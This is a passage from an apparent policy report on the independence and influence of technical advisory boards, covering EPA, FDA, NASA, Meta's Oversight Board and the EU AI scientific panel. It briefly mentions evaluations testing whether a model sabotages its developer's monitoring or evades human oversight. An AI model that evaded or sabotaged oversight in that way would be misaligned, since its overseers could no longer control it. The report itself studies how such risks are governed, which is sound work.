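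In October 2017 EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred anyone with a current EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees, arguing that scientists who take the agency's money are not independent of it. This is a reasonable worry in principle, but the bar excluded many leading specialists on air pollution, because EPA funds a lot of research in that field. It did not apply to people who worked or consulted for the industries EPA regulates, so they could take the seats that grant holders left.

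In 2020 a federal judge in New York and the federal appeals court in Washington both ruled that EPA had not properly justified the change, and the agency dropped it. But neither court ruled that an agency must let grant holders serve, so a ban with a better explanation might have survived.

In October 2018, Pruitt's successor Andrew Wheeler dissolved a panel of about twenty specialists who were supposed to help the committee review the limits on fine particles. The committee told him the following spring that it lacked the expertise to do the review alone and asked him to reinstate the panel. Wheeler gave it a pool of consultants instead. The dismissed specialists met anyway, hosted by an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and recommended a stricter annual limit. Most of the official committee advised keeping the existing limit, and in 2020 EPA kept it.

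President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee in March 2021 and appointed a new one, mostly of academics. The outgoing chairman, the consultant Tony Cox, and Stanley Young, a statistician on another EPA board, sued, arguing that the new membership was not "fairly balanced" because it left out industry. They did not get their seats back. EPA tightened the annual limit in 2024.

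In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members again. The acting administrator called this a "reset", according to The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*. Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* reported that some of the advisers dismissed from the committee and EPA's general science board had two or three years left in their terms. EPA (2025) called for nominations that March, but the committee had no members until March 2026.

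Cox is chairman again, and Young also has a seat. According to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026), the others are an eye doctor, two officials from state environmental agencies, and employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin said the new committee would give "rigorous, independent, evidence-based" advice, and that the two state officials would give the states a stronger voice. Reilly and Guillén (2026) reported in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that none of the seven is an academic researcher, although academics usually fill most of the seats and many were nominated.

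The committee had reserved seats, fixed terms and access to the courts, but none of these stopped three administrations in a row from choosing the advisers they wanted. The law reserves a seat for a physician, for example, but does not require the physician to know anything about air pollution. Regan had a better case for his replacements than Pruitt or Zeldin because he brought back specialists. But by dismissing everyone at once, he made it easier for the next administration to do the same.

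Some of the former advisers are now regrouping under two nonprofits (Borst, 2026, *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*). Regrouping keeps their expertise in public view, as it did in 2019. But EPA has no duty to answer them, and they now depend on advocacy groups for a platform.

### Agenda: the biosecurity board's reversal

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the government on biological research that someone could misuse. In late 2011 the government asked it whether two journals should each publish a paper on how H5N1, a bird flu virus, might become able to spread between mammals. The board unanimously recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and backed full publication of both, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

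There were respectable reasons for the reversal. The revised papers explained the findings more clearly, and officials had found no workable way to share the missing details only with people who needed them.

In a letter to NIH that later became public, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers in a way that was bound to produce this result. He thought the board had heard too much from people with a stake in publication and too little from disinterested experts. NIH, which had funded both studies and ran the board's office, denied steering the meeting.

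The board may have reached the right answer at a badly arranged meeting, so the outcome does not settle the dispute. Influence over an agenda is also hard to prove, because someone can exert it without dismissing a member or refusing a document. The recorded vote showed outsiders that a third of the voting members disagreed about one paper, but not whether different speakers would have changed the result. Osterholm would have had much less to object to if the members had chosen the speakers themselves.

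### Money: boards that mine owners pay for

In August 2014 a dam at the Mount Polley mine in British Columbia collapsed and released about 25 million cubic metres of water and tailings, the ground-up rock left over after a mine extracts the metal. The designers had missed a weak layer of clay under the dam. An expert panel concluded that more government inspections would not have prevented the failure. It recommended that mines get independent specialists to question their designs, and in 2016 the province began requiring mines with tailings dams to have independent tailings review boards.

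The mine owner picks and pays the board's members. The province tries to limit the owner's influence by approving the board's terms of reference and the members' qualifications. The regulator also receives a yearly report on the board's work, including whether the dam's design and operation meet good practice.

These boards fail two of the four tests, because their members are paid by the operator and advise it first. They probably see more than most public boards, though, since an owner has little reason to pay for advice and then withhold the drawings. The owner also pays for the review of its own hazard. The danger is that a strict reviewer will lose the next contract. But senior dam engineers also have reputations to protect, and one who approves a dam that later collapses could badly damage theirs.

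AI evaluators face a similar problem. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets out terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter, which more than 100 people signed, proposes that the companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. These terms are sensible, but a company could meet all of them and still decline to renew the contract of an evaluator it disliked.

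Charitable funding does not fully solve this either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links between AI companies, the billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and the evaluators those charities support. He asks how the public would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. These links do not show that any evaluator softened a finding. But he argues that the appearance of independence matters too, and he is right in the case of a body whose main asset is its reputation.

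Someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator. A panel advising California's governor suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to state-licensed auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers could still pay for the evaluations, but they could no longer reward a friendly auditor with more work. The auditors would depend more on the state, so the assignments would need to follow published rules.

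### Information: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board oversees a company rather than advising a public authority, so it is not a board in the strict sense. It can overturn a decision on an individual post, but its broader recommendations are only advice, and Meta has 60 days to respond to them.

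Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut off the money after a decision it dislikes. This safeguard seems to work reasonably well. In September 2026 the board publicly opposed Meta's plan to replace professional fact-checkers in Latin America with notes written by users, according to AFP's *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*. The board also called Meta's rules on AI-generated content "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*.

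Getting Meta to act on the Oversight Board's recommendations is harder. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. But a response can be a refusal, and Engadget notes that Meta has not agreed to carry out many of the recent recommendations on labelling AI content.

Secure funding also did not guarantee that the Oversight Board received accurate information. In 2021 the board asked about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users an extra review before the company removed them. The company said that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The board learned that this answer was misleading only when newspapers reported, from leaked documents, that cross-check covered millions of users. It then complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming.

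Members of the Oversight Board now want AI developers to learn from its experience. Suzanne Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Just Security, 2026) discusses what independent oversight of frontier AI has to get right, and the Oversight Board followed in October with an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). In *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* (Tech Policy Press), her colleagues criticise the trust whose appointees hold a majority on Anthropic's board of directors, because its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it using powers that are poorly understood. The Oversight Board publishes its decisions, so outsiders can at least check what it asked for and what Meta did about it.

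A formal right to information helps, but Order 140.1 limited the defence board's access even though a statute guaranteed it. An outside board also needs people inside the company who can tell whether the records are complete, such as an internal auditor or a risk officer whose job does not depend on releasing products.

AI developers had promised little of this when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. It scored each plan against 65 criteria drawn largely from other dangerous industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic, at 75 percent, described a similar position in detail. The review measured written commitments, so a company may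 have done better or worse in practice. Still, Stelling and colleagues found that better governance was feasible, because a company that copied the best existing commitment on each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent.

Employees can fill some of this gap if they feel safe talking to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, that fear would leave an evaluator more dependent on official answers.

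### Careers and goodwill: the METR statement

Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers because they want the developers to keep working with them. Evaluators rarely say this in public, and it is more persuasive coming from one of them than from a critic who suspects it.

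A company can influence an evaluator without threatening them. An evaluator choosing between "we found serious problems" and "we found areas for improvement" knows that the company will read the report before deciding whom to invite next time. This can soften the report without the evaluator noticing, and a rule against bribes or payment for favourable findings does not prevent it.

Job prospects also put pressure on evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard checks current employment but misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who, in the middle of an evaluation, receives a job offer from the developer at four times their salary. The standard also cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

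METR asks its staff to imagine publishing the full details of any potential conflict of interest and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. This is a better test than a fixed list of forbidden relationships, because it can catch a conflict nobody thought to list. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think.

Waiting periods between jobs at a developer and jobs overseeing it would help, though they would shrink an already small pool of experts. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. An evaluator who softens a finding then risks embarrassment if another reports it plainly. Members of a public board don't need the developer's invitation to keep their seats, but they might still want a job with the developer afterwards.

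### Can a board be purely technical?

Boards often defend their independence by saying that they deal only with science and leave policy to others. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, challenged this idea in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about advisory committees at EPA and the FDA, including the Clean Air committee.

Jasanoff's starting point is that regulators need answers before the research is finished, so their advisers must decide which studies to trust, how to fill gaps in the data and how much evidence is enough. She argued that no fixed line separates science from policy in these decisions. Officials and advisers negotiate the line as they go, and the outcome affects who has power, because experts answer the questions that everyone agrees to call scientific and officials answer the ones called policy.

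In the dispute over fine particles, for example, Cox wanted stronger proof that particles cause deaths at low concentrations, whereas the dismissed specialists thought the existing population studies justified a stricter limit. A statistician can estimate how likely those studies are to be misleading. But the decision to wait for better proof also depends on whether the risk of a mistake should fall on companies, which might pay for unnecessary filters, or on people who would breathe dirty air in the meantime. Both sides presented their position as sound science, but both positions depended on a view about who should bear that risk.

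A frontier AI board would constantly have to combine technical findings with judgments about acceptable risk. Suppose testers spend three weeks trying to make a model sabotage its developer's monitoring and fail. How reassuring that is depends partly on the quality of the tests and partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. A board that calls its whole conclusion technical hides the second part, and it will look dishonest when an opponent points this out. It could instead state its assumptions. For instance, it could say that if the regulator wants only a very small chance of losing control of the model, the evidence is good enough for use inside the company but not for public release. The regulator could then disagree about the acceptable risk without disputing the tests.

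Officials can misuse Jasanoff's argument. If the line between science and policy is negotiable, an administration can call any unwelcome finding a policy opinion and replace the people who reached it. But some facts are not negotiable, such as the weakness of the clay under the Mount Polley dam, which was the same whoever held office. Jasanoff's argument is a reason to be open about judgements, but it does not justify appointing advisers who ignore the evidence.

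### The case for staying close

The opposing view is that distance from developers is overrated. An adviser who has no contact with them knows only what they choose to publish, which is not much for a technology that changes every few months. Many of the people who understand how companies train the newest models work at those companies or used to. A board that excluded all these people would be very independent, but its members might not know what to ask.

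*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluator Apollo Research, supports giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to how companies train, test and deploy models. It warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results hold beyond the specific settings of a test. An evaluator who can watch how a company uses a model has a better chance of finding out.

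This argument is right about access, but it doesn't justify letting the developer control the terms. American reactor inspectors work at the plants every day and know the staff well, but the NRC employs and assigns them. It also moves them after some years so that they don't grow too comfortable. AI evaluators have no such employer. thezvi welcomed OpenAI's November agreements with four credible assessors, but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. No regulator could hold him to that pledge.

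A public board can leave close work with companies to others, and the reactor safety committee leaves it to the regulator's staff. Embedded evaluators could do this work for frontier AI, provided that the board could see their unedited findings and question them without the developer in the room.

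## Do regulators follow the advice, and does it make anything safer?

Even a well-informed board with no ties to the developer may make no difference. People who argue about whether boards work often confuse three outcomes:

1. Advice followed: the authority decides as the board recommended.
2. Conduct changed: the operator does something it would not otherwise have done.
3. Harm prevented: because of that change, an accident or injury does not happen.

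Accepting advice does not guarantee that the work gets done, or that the work makes anything safer. The Department of Energy accepted much of the defence nuclear board's Recommendation 2020-1, but parts of the work were still overdue six years later. NuScale changed its reactor after the reactor committee noticed the boron problem, but nobody knows whether the original design would have had an accident.

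### How often the FDA agrees with its advisers

Whether regulators follow advice is easier to measure than whether the advice makes anything safer, and the FDA, the American medicines regulator, is the best place to measure it. The agency has about 30 advisory committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). They often vote on a specific question, such as whether to approve a new drug, and the FDA then makes its own decision, so researchers can compare the votes with the decisions.

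Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared the FDA's actions with its advisory committees' majority votes on one main question from each of 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's action differed from the vote in 22 percent of cases. According to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 62 of these cases and more lenient in 21. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. Zhang and her colleagues found no link between disagreement and media coverage, public speakers or the members' conflicts of interest.

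*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be matched with a decision, the FDA had agreed with 88 percent by November 2022. When it disagreed, it usually approved a drug that its advisers had voted against.

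The studies seem to contradict each other, but much of the difference comes from when they counted. Zhang and her colleagues gave the FDA a year to act. Daval and colleagues measured agreement on new drugs twice:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had agreed after one year | FDA had agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

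The last column leaves out eight early votes that the committees later replaced with a second vote on the same drug.

After one year, the FDA had not yet approved 22 drugs that the committees had supported and had approved only 8 that they had opposed. By late 2022, 5 supported drugs were still unapproved and 20 opposed drugs had been approved. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A late approval does not mean that the FDA ignored the advice, because the company may have produced better evidence in the meantime.

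Still, the advisers rarely saw new evidence. Of the 26 drugs that the FDA eventually approved after a first negative vote, only six went back to a committee, which supported all six the second time. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, suggests that the FDA avoids a second meeting to protect its reputation, which is possible but cannot be confirmed from votes and approval dates.

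The results for safety actions, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product, are less consistent. In the earlier study, the FDA went against the committee in 13 of 27 cases, and in 12 of those it had not taken the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues found agreement in 23 of 26. Their longer follow-up may explain part of the difference, but a warning added years late does not protect patients who took the drug before then.

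### Why agreement does not prove influence

Daval and colleagues point out that a high rate of agreement between a committee and the FDA has at least three possible explanations. The committee may persuade the FDA, its members may predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the meeting to get the answer it wants.

The FDA and its advisory committee would agree on some drugs even if nobody at the FDA read the committee's advice. Suppose that every drug has a right answer, and that the FDA's staff and the committee each find it 94 percent of the time, independently of each other. They will both be right about 88 percent of the time and both wrong less than 1 percent of the time, so they will agree on about 89 percent of drugs. This is almost exactly the rate that Daval and colleagues found.

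*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one weak test of whether the FDA arranges its meetings to get the answers it wants. It covers 88 drug meetings and reports 85 percent agreement overall between votes and FDA decisions. Half of the voters were temporary members, whom the FDA appoints for a single meeting. If the FDA chose them for their opinions, their votes should match its decisions more often than permanent members' votes do. They did so slightly more often, at 87.5 percent against 80.7 percent, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

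The FDA also chooses which drugs a committee reviews. Some researchers have questioned whether it has "stable, transparent criteria" for this, according to RAPS's *FDA’s use of adcomms prior to drug approval*. The yearly number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while the rate of agreement stayed roughly the same. An agency could therefore consult its advisers on very few decisions and still report that it nearly always follows their advice.

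Cases where the agency stated its view before the vote are more informative. The FDA had twice rejected RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, most recently in April 2026. Before a July meeting, the agency's reviewers argued that the main trial was "not interpretable", but the committee voted 10 to 3 for approval (BioSpace, *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*). The FDA approved the treatment in August (BioSpace, *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*).

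The vote may have changed the minds of the FDA's new leaders, or it may have given them a good reason to do what they already wanted to do. The commissioner and the head of the centre responsible for RP1 had both left in the spring, and the temporary leaders had already begun reversing their predecessors' decisions on other treatments.

### Fewer meetings in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop asking committees to review individual drugs. He called the meetings redundant and "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The high rate of agreement gives this argument some support, because a committee that only confirms the staff's conclusions takes time and changes nothing. But the staff may work more carefully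 when they know outside experts will question them in public, and the votes do not measure this effect.

The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and went against the committee after three of them. From 2020 to 2024, it did so 16 percent of the time. The figures come from the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven meetings are too few to show a change in attitude, since even at the old rate there would be about a 9 percent chance of three or more disagreements.

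The fall in meetings is better evidence of a change. No committee reviewed a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. In the summer of 2025, the FDA convened "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause, and critics found the panels one-sided. Daval and his colleague Aaron Kesselheim questioned whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act allows the FDA to use such panels in place of committees, according to RAPS's *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate*. FDA officials told GAO that the Act does not apply to the panels.

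The FDA's advisory committees have been busier since. In June 2026, one unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had refused to review earlier that year (Alvarado, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, 2026). In September, the FDA began a national drive to recruit more scientific experts and consumer representatives (Akin, *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees*, 2026).

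Following an advisory panel's recommendations does not necessarily make medicine safer. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that in July an FDA panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. If the FDA follows a recommendation like this, its rate of agreement with its panels goes up, but patients may be worse off.

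### NASA's safety panel

Spaceflight is a better place to look for evidence that a board's advice changed conduct and prevented harm, because failures there are so visible. In 1967 a fire during a launch-pad test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Congress then created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to advise NASA's Administrator on the safety of the agency's operations, facilities and staff. NASA runs the missions and decides whether they are safe enough to fly, so the panel, like the defence nuclear board, advises the organisation whose work it examines.

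On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. FlightGlobal reported that the accident investigators and members of Congress criticised the lack of influence of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. That September all nine panel members and both consultants resigned. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission", according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003).

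Some members of NASA's safety panel complained that the agency had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003). One of them, Art Zygielbaum, said NASA had ignored problems that led to the loss of Columbia and was doing little about safety flaws on the space station. Representative Ralph Hall agreed that the panel's advice "has rarely been heeded", in a statement quoted by NASA Watch.

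If they were right, the panel failed at the first step because NASA did not follow its advice, and replacing the members would not have fixed that. But advisers have an obvious reason to say after an accident that they were ignored, and a panel that raises concerns about the shuttle every year will eventually be right. The strongest evidence would be a warning specific enough to act on before the accident. A general concern about budgets or ageing equipment would not have led engineers to check Columbia's wing for damage from a piece of insulating foam.

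NASA appointed nine new members to its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel under a new charter that November. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) notes that the NASA Authorization Act of 2005 then strengthened the panel's reporting duty, and that its annual report now goes to Congress as well as the Administrator. NASA therefore cannot keep the panel's main findings from Congress, as the Atomic Energy Commission tried to do with the Fermi reactor letter, but it still does not have to act on the public report.

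The panel kept working after NASA disbanded more than half of its advisory boards in 2025, and released its next annual report in February 2026. According to NASA, the report warned of connected problems with staffing, budgets, technical authority and the way NASA buys spacecraft and services. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that budget cuts were shrinking the workforce to its smallest size since 1960, and that contracts to buy a service, instead of a spacecraft that NASA owns, were blurring responsibility for safety. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reported that the panel urged NASA to adjust these contracts and strengthen its oversight.

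NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said that independent assessments like this "will make NASA better". The chairman of the House science committee also praised the panel's work in *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2025 Annual Report*. Praise doesn't commit anyone to act, so a better test is whether NASA rewrites the contracts and Congress pays for more engineers. The reporting duty is useful here because the Administrator does not set NASA's budget.

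### What the record cannot show

The shuttle's flight record does not show whether the strengthened panel made it safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but it had lost only two crews in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already about 67 percent. If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance would have been about 82 percent. The clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the risk fell. NASA also made many other changes after the accident, so even a clear improvement would not show what the panel had contributed.

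There is no comparison group to show whether boards improve safety. NASA had a safety panel throughout the shuttle programme, and since 1957 every American commercial power reactor has needed a report from the reactor committee before getting a licence. Comparing industries that have boards with industries that don't would be misleading, because governments tend to set up boards where the danger is already high, often just after a disaster. Boards could therefore look harmful. Comparing the years before and after a disaster could make them look more effective than they are, because disasters are rare and the following years would usually look better even if nobody had changed anything.

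Prevented accidents are also hard to count. If a board persuades an operator to replace a valve that would have failed ten years later, the only record is a letter recommending the replacement. This makes it hard to credit a board that works, and it also lets a useless board claim to have prevented accidents.

Better studies are possible, at least for the first two outcomes. At almost no cost, a regulator could write down its provisional decision before the board meets, seal it, and publish it with the final decision. Researchers could then count how often the regulator changed its mind after hearing the board, which an agreement rate does not measure.

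Random selection would give stronger evidence. The FDA already decides on most new drugs without a committee. It could use a lottery to choose which borderline applications go to one, and researchers could check years later which group had more safety warnings and withdrawals. But the committees voted on only eight new drugs in 2021, so a trial might need decades to give a clear answer unless the FDA referred far more drugs to them.

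Where accidents are too rare to compare, researchers could count dangerous faults instead. They could start with British Columbia's 2016 rule on review boards for mine dams, comparing the province's dams with similar ones in places without such a rule, before and after the change. They could not rely on the faults that the boards report, because a good board finds more faults, which would make its dams look less safe. Outside inspectors would have to examine both groups of dams in the same way and record how many serious faults they found and how long the owners took to fix them.

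## What can the EU's scientific panel on AI do, and what has it done?

The EU's scientific panel on AI is too new for studies like these, but it is the closest existing example of a technical advisory board for frontier AI. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, two months after the Commission appointed the panel.

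Article 68 of the Act, which requires the Commission to create the panel, took effect in August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. Most of the working rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Abolishing the panel would therefore take new EU legislation, but the Commission can change the working rules itself after putting the changes to a committee of national officials.

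### Sixty members

The regulation allows up to 60 members, and the Commission filled every seat. It invited applications in June 2025 in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (European Commission, 2025) and announced the members on 1 June 2026. On the same day it appointed an Advisory Forum for industry, civil society and academia, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). The panel can therefore leave it to the forum to represent these groups' interests.

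Nationality still affects who is chosen. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gets at least one member if suitable people apply, and no more than three. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. They hold 49 of the 60 on the European Commission's published list, one more than the minimum. The other 11 members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, had supported seats for people from other countries because expertise on these risks is scarce everywhere.

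Members serve as individuals and do not represent their countries. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The Commission can dismiss a member who no longer meets the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no general power to remove members. This is stronger formal protection than American advisers had in January 2025. But all 60 terms began together, so the Commission could replace the whole panel when they expire in mid-2028.

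### How the panel gets work and information

The AI Office can ask the panel how to test models, or whether a particular model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. National authorities that check AI products on the market can also ask the panel for help, but they have to apply through the AI Office, which decides within two weeks and must give reasons if it refuses. Members can also start work on their own initiative at any time.

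Because the panel has sixty members, small groups do the work. After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur to lead each task and two contributors. It pays them only if the AI Office requested the task. For other work, members receive at most their travel expenses.

The AI Office also has a lot of influence over the panel's procedures. It provides the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure, including those on voting, so the AI Office can in effect veto the decision-making rules of the panel that advises it.

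The panel cannot demand documents directly from a developer. If a rapporteur needs some, a third of the members, or 20 people on a full panel, must first support the request. The rapporteur must then show the AI Office that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to weigh the request against the developer's trade secrets. If it agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send.

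Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents sent in response, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members would have to rely on what these three could tell them, even when voting on a warning about the developer's model.

### The qualified alert

That warning is the qualified alert, which Article 90 of the Act created. It is the panel's strongest tool because it obliges the AI Office to make a decision. The regulation and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) set out how it works:

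1. Members need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. They write down the relevant facts and their reasons, and they include the developer's contact details.
3. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert. On a full panel that is 31 people.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
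5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the developer. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.
6. Before it acts, it informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission on the measures.

The evidence threshold is fairly low, which makes sense for outsiders who may have nothing more than published research or a tip. But the risk has to be concrete, so a general warning that safeguards are falling behind capabilities, like the UN panel's in July, would not be enough.

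The regulation requires a majority of all members, or 31 votes, for an alert, so abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against it. If ten members stepped aside because of a possible conflict of interest, 31 of the remaining 50, or 62 percent, would have to agree. The rules of procedure could make 31 votes much easier to reach, because they may allow a "silence procedure", which usually means that members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing.

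The two-week deadline is shorter than the 45 days that the US Secretary of Energy has to answer the defence nuclear board, but it starts only once the alert is complete. The AI Office can keep asking for more information until it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. The regulation sets no limit on these requests.

The AI Office also doesn't have to explain why it closed an alert, even when 31 panel members have warned of a systemic risk. This is odd, because it must give reasons when 20 members ask it to request documents, such as a developer's test results, and it refuses.

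The regulation doesn't require anyone to tell the developer about an alert. The developer would probably learn that something was wrong when a formal request for information arrived. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but these need not reveal that the panel prompted it. If the AI Office closes the alert, the developer may never hear of it.

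This secrecy makes it harder for a company to lobby members before the vote. It also means the panel could base its vote on a mistake that the developer would have quickly corrected. The panel can hold a hearing with outsiders if at least three members want one and the chair agrees, but the secretariat has to publish who took part and what the hearing concluded.

### Members and their employers

Under the regulation, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interest that people could reasonably think compromises their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations.

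The ban on jobs and contracts covers a member's own ties during the term, but it does not mention the contracts of the member's employer. This matters for people who work for evaluators, because evaluators depend on developers for access.

Charlotte Stix, a panel member, was at the evaluator Apollo Research in November 2025, when Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) published a report on preparing for a loss of control over AI. A year later Apollo signed its agreement to assess OpenAI's models. An Apollo employee could sit on the panel without breaking the ban, because the agreement is with Apollo, not its individual staff.

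An affiliation like this does not show that a member has a conflict of interest. Stix may have changed jobs, or her work may not involve OpenAI. Readers can check her declaration of interest and any decision by the secretariat to keep her off particular tasks.

The AI Office seems to expect more from outside evaluators than the regulation requires of panel members. In July 2026 it proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, they should be free from a developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The AI Office could therefore give an evaluator a poor score for financial independence even though the rules allow one of the evaluator's employees to sit on the panel.

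But excluding everyone who works for an evaluator would deprive the panel of scarce expertise. The Commission itself has hired the evaluator METR and other specialists to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times (2026). METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, so it works with both the Commission and a company the Commission regulates.

A better answer is for members to step aside when their employer works with the developer in question. The regulation requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it chooses members for a task, but it has no similar rule for votes on alerts. Unless the rules of procedure add one, a member whose employer tests a model could vote on whether the panel issues an alert about it.

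The panel clearly passes three of the four tests of an independent technical advisory board: it is permanent, its members serve because of their expertise, and the AI Office makes the final decisions. Whether it passes the fourth, financial independence, depends on the members' declarations of interests and how strictly the secretariat acts on them.

### Which gaps are deliberate?

Four of the nine matters that a board's remit must settle largely determine how much the AI Office can steer or ignore the panel.

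| Matter | What the panel has | What it lacks | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Members can start their own work and prepare alerts | Pay for that work, and control over who leads assigned tasks | Yes |
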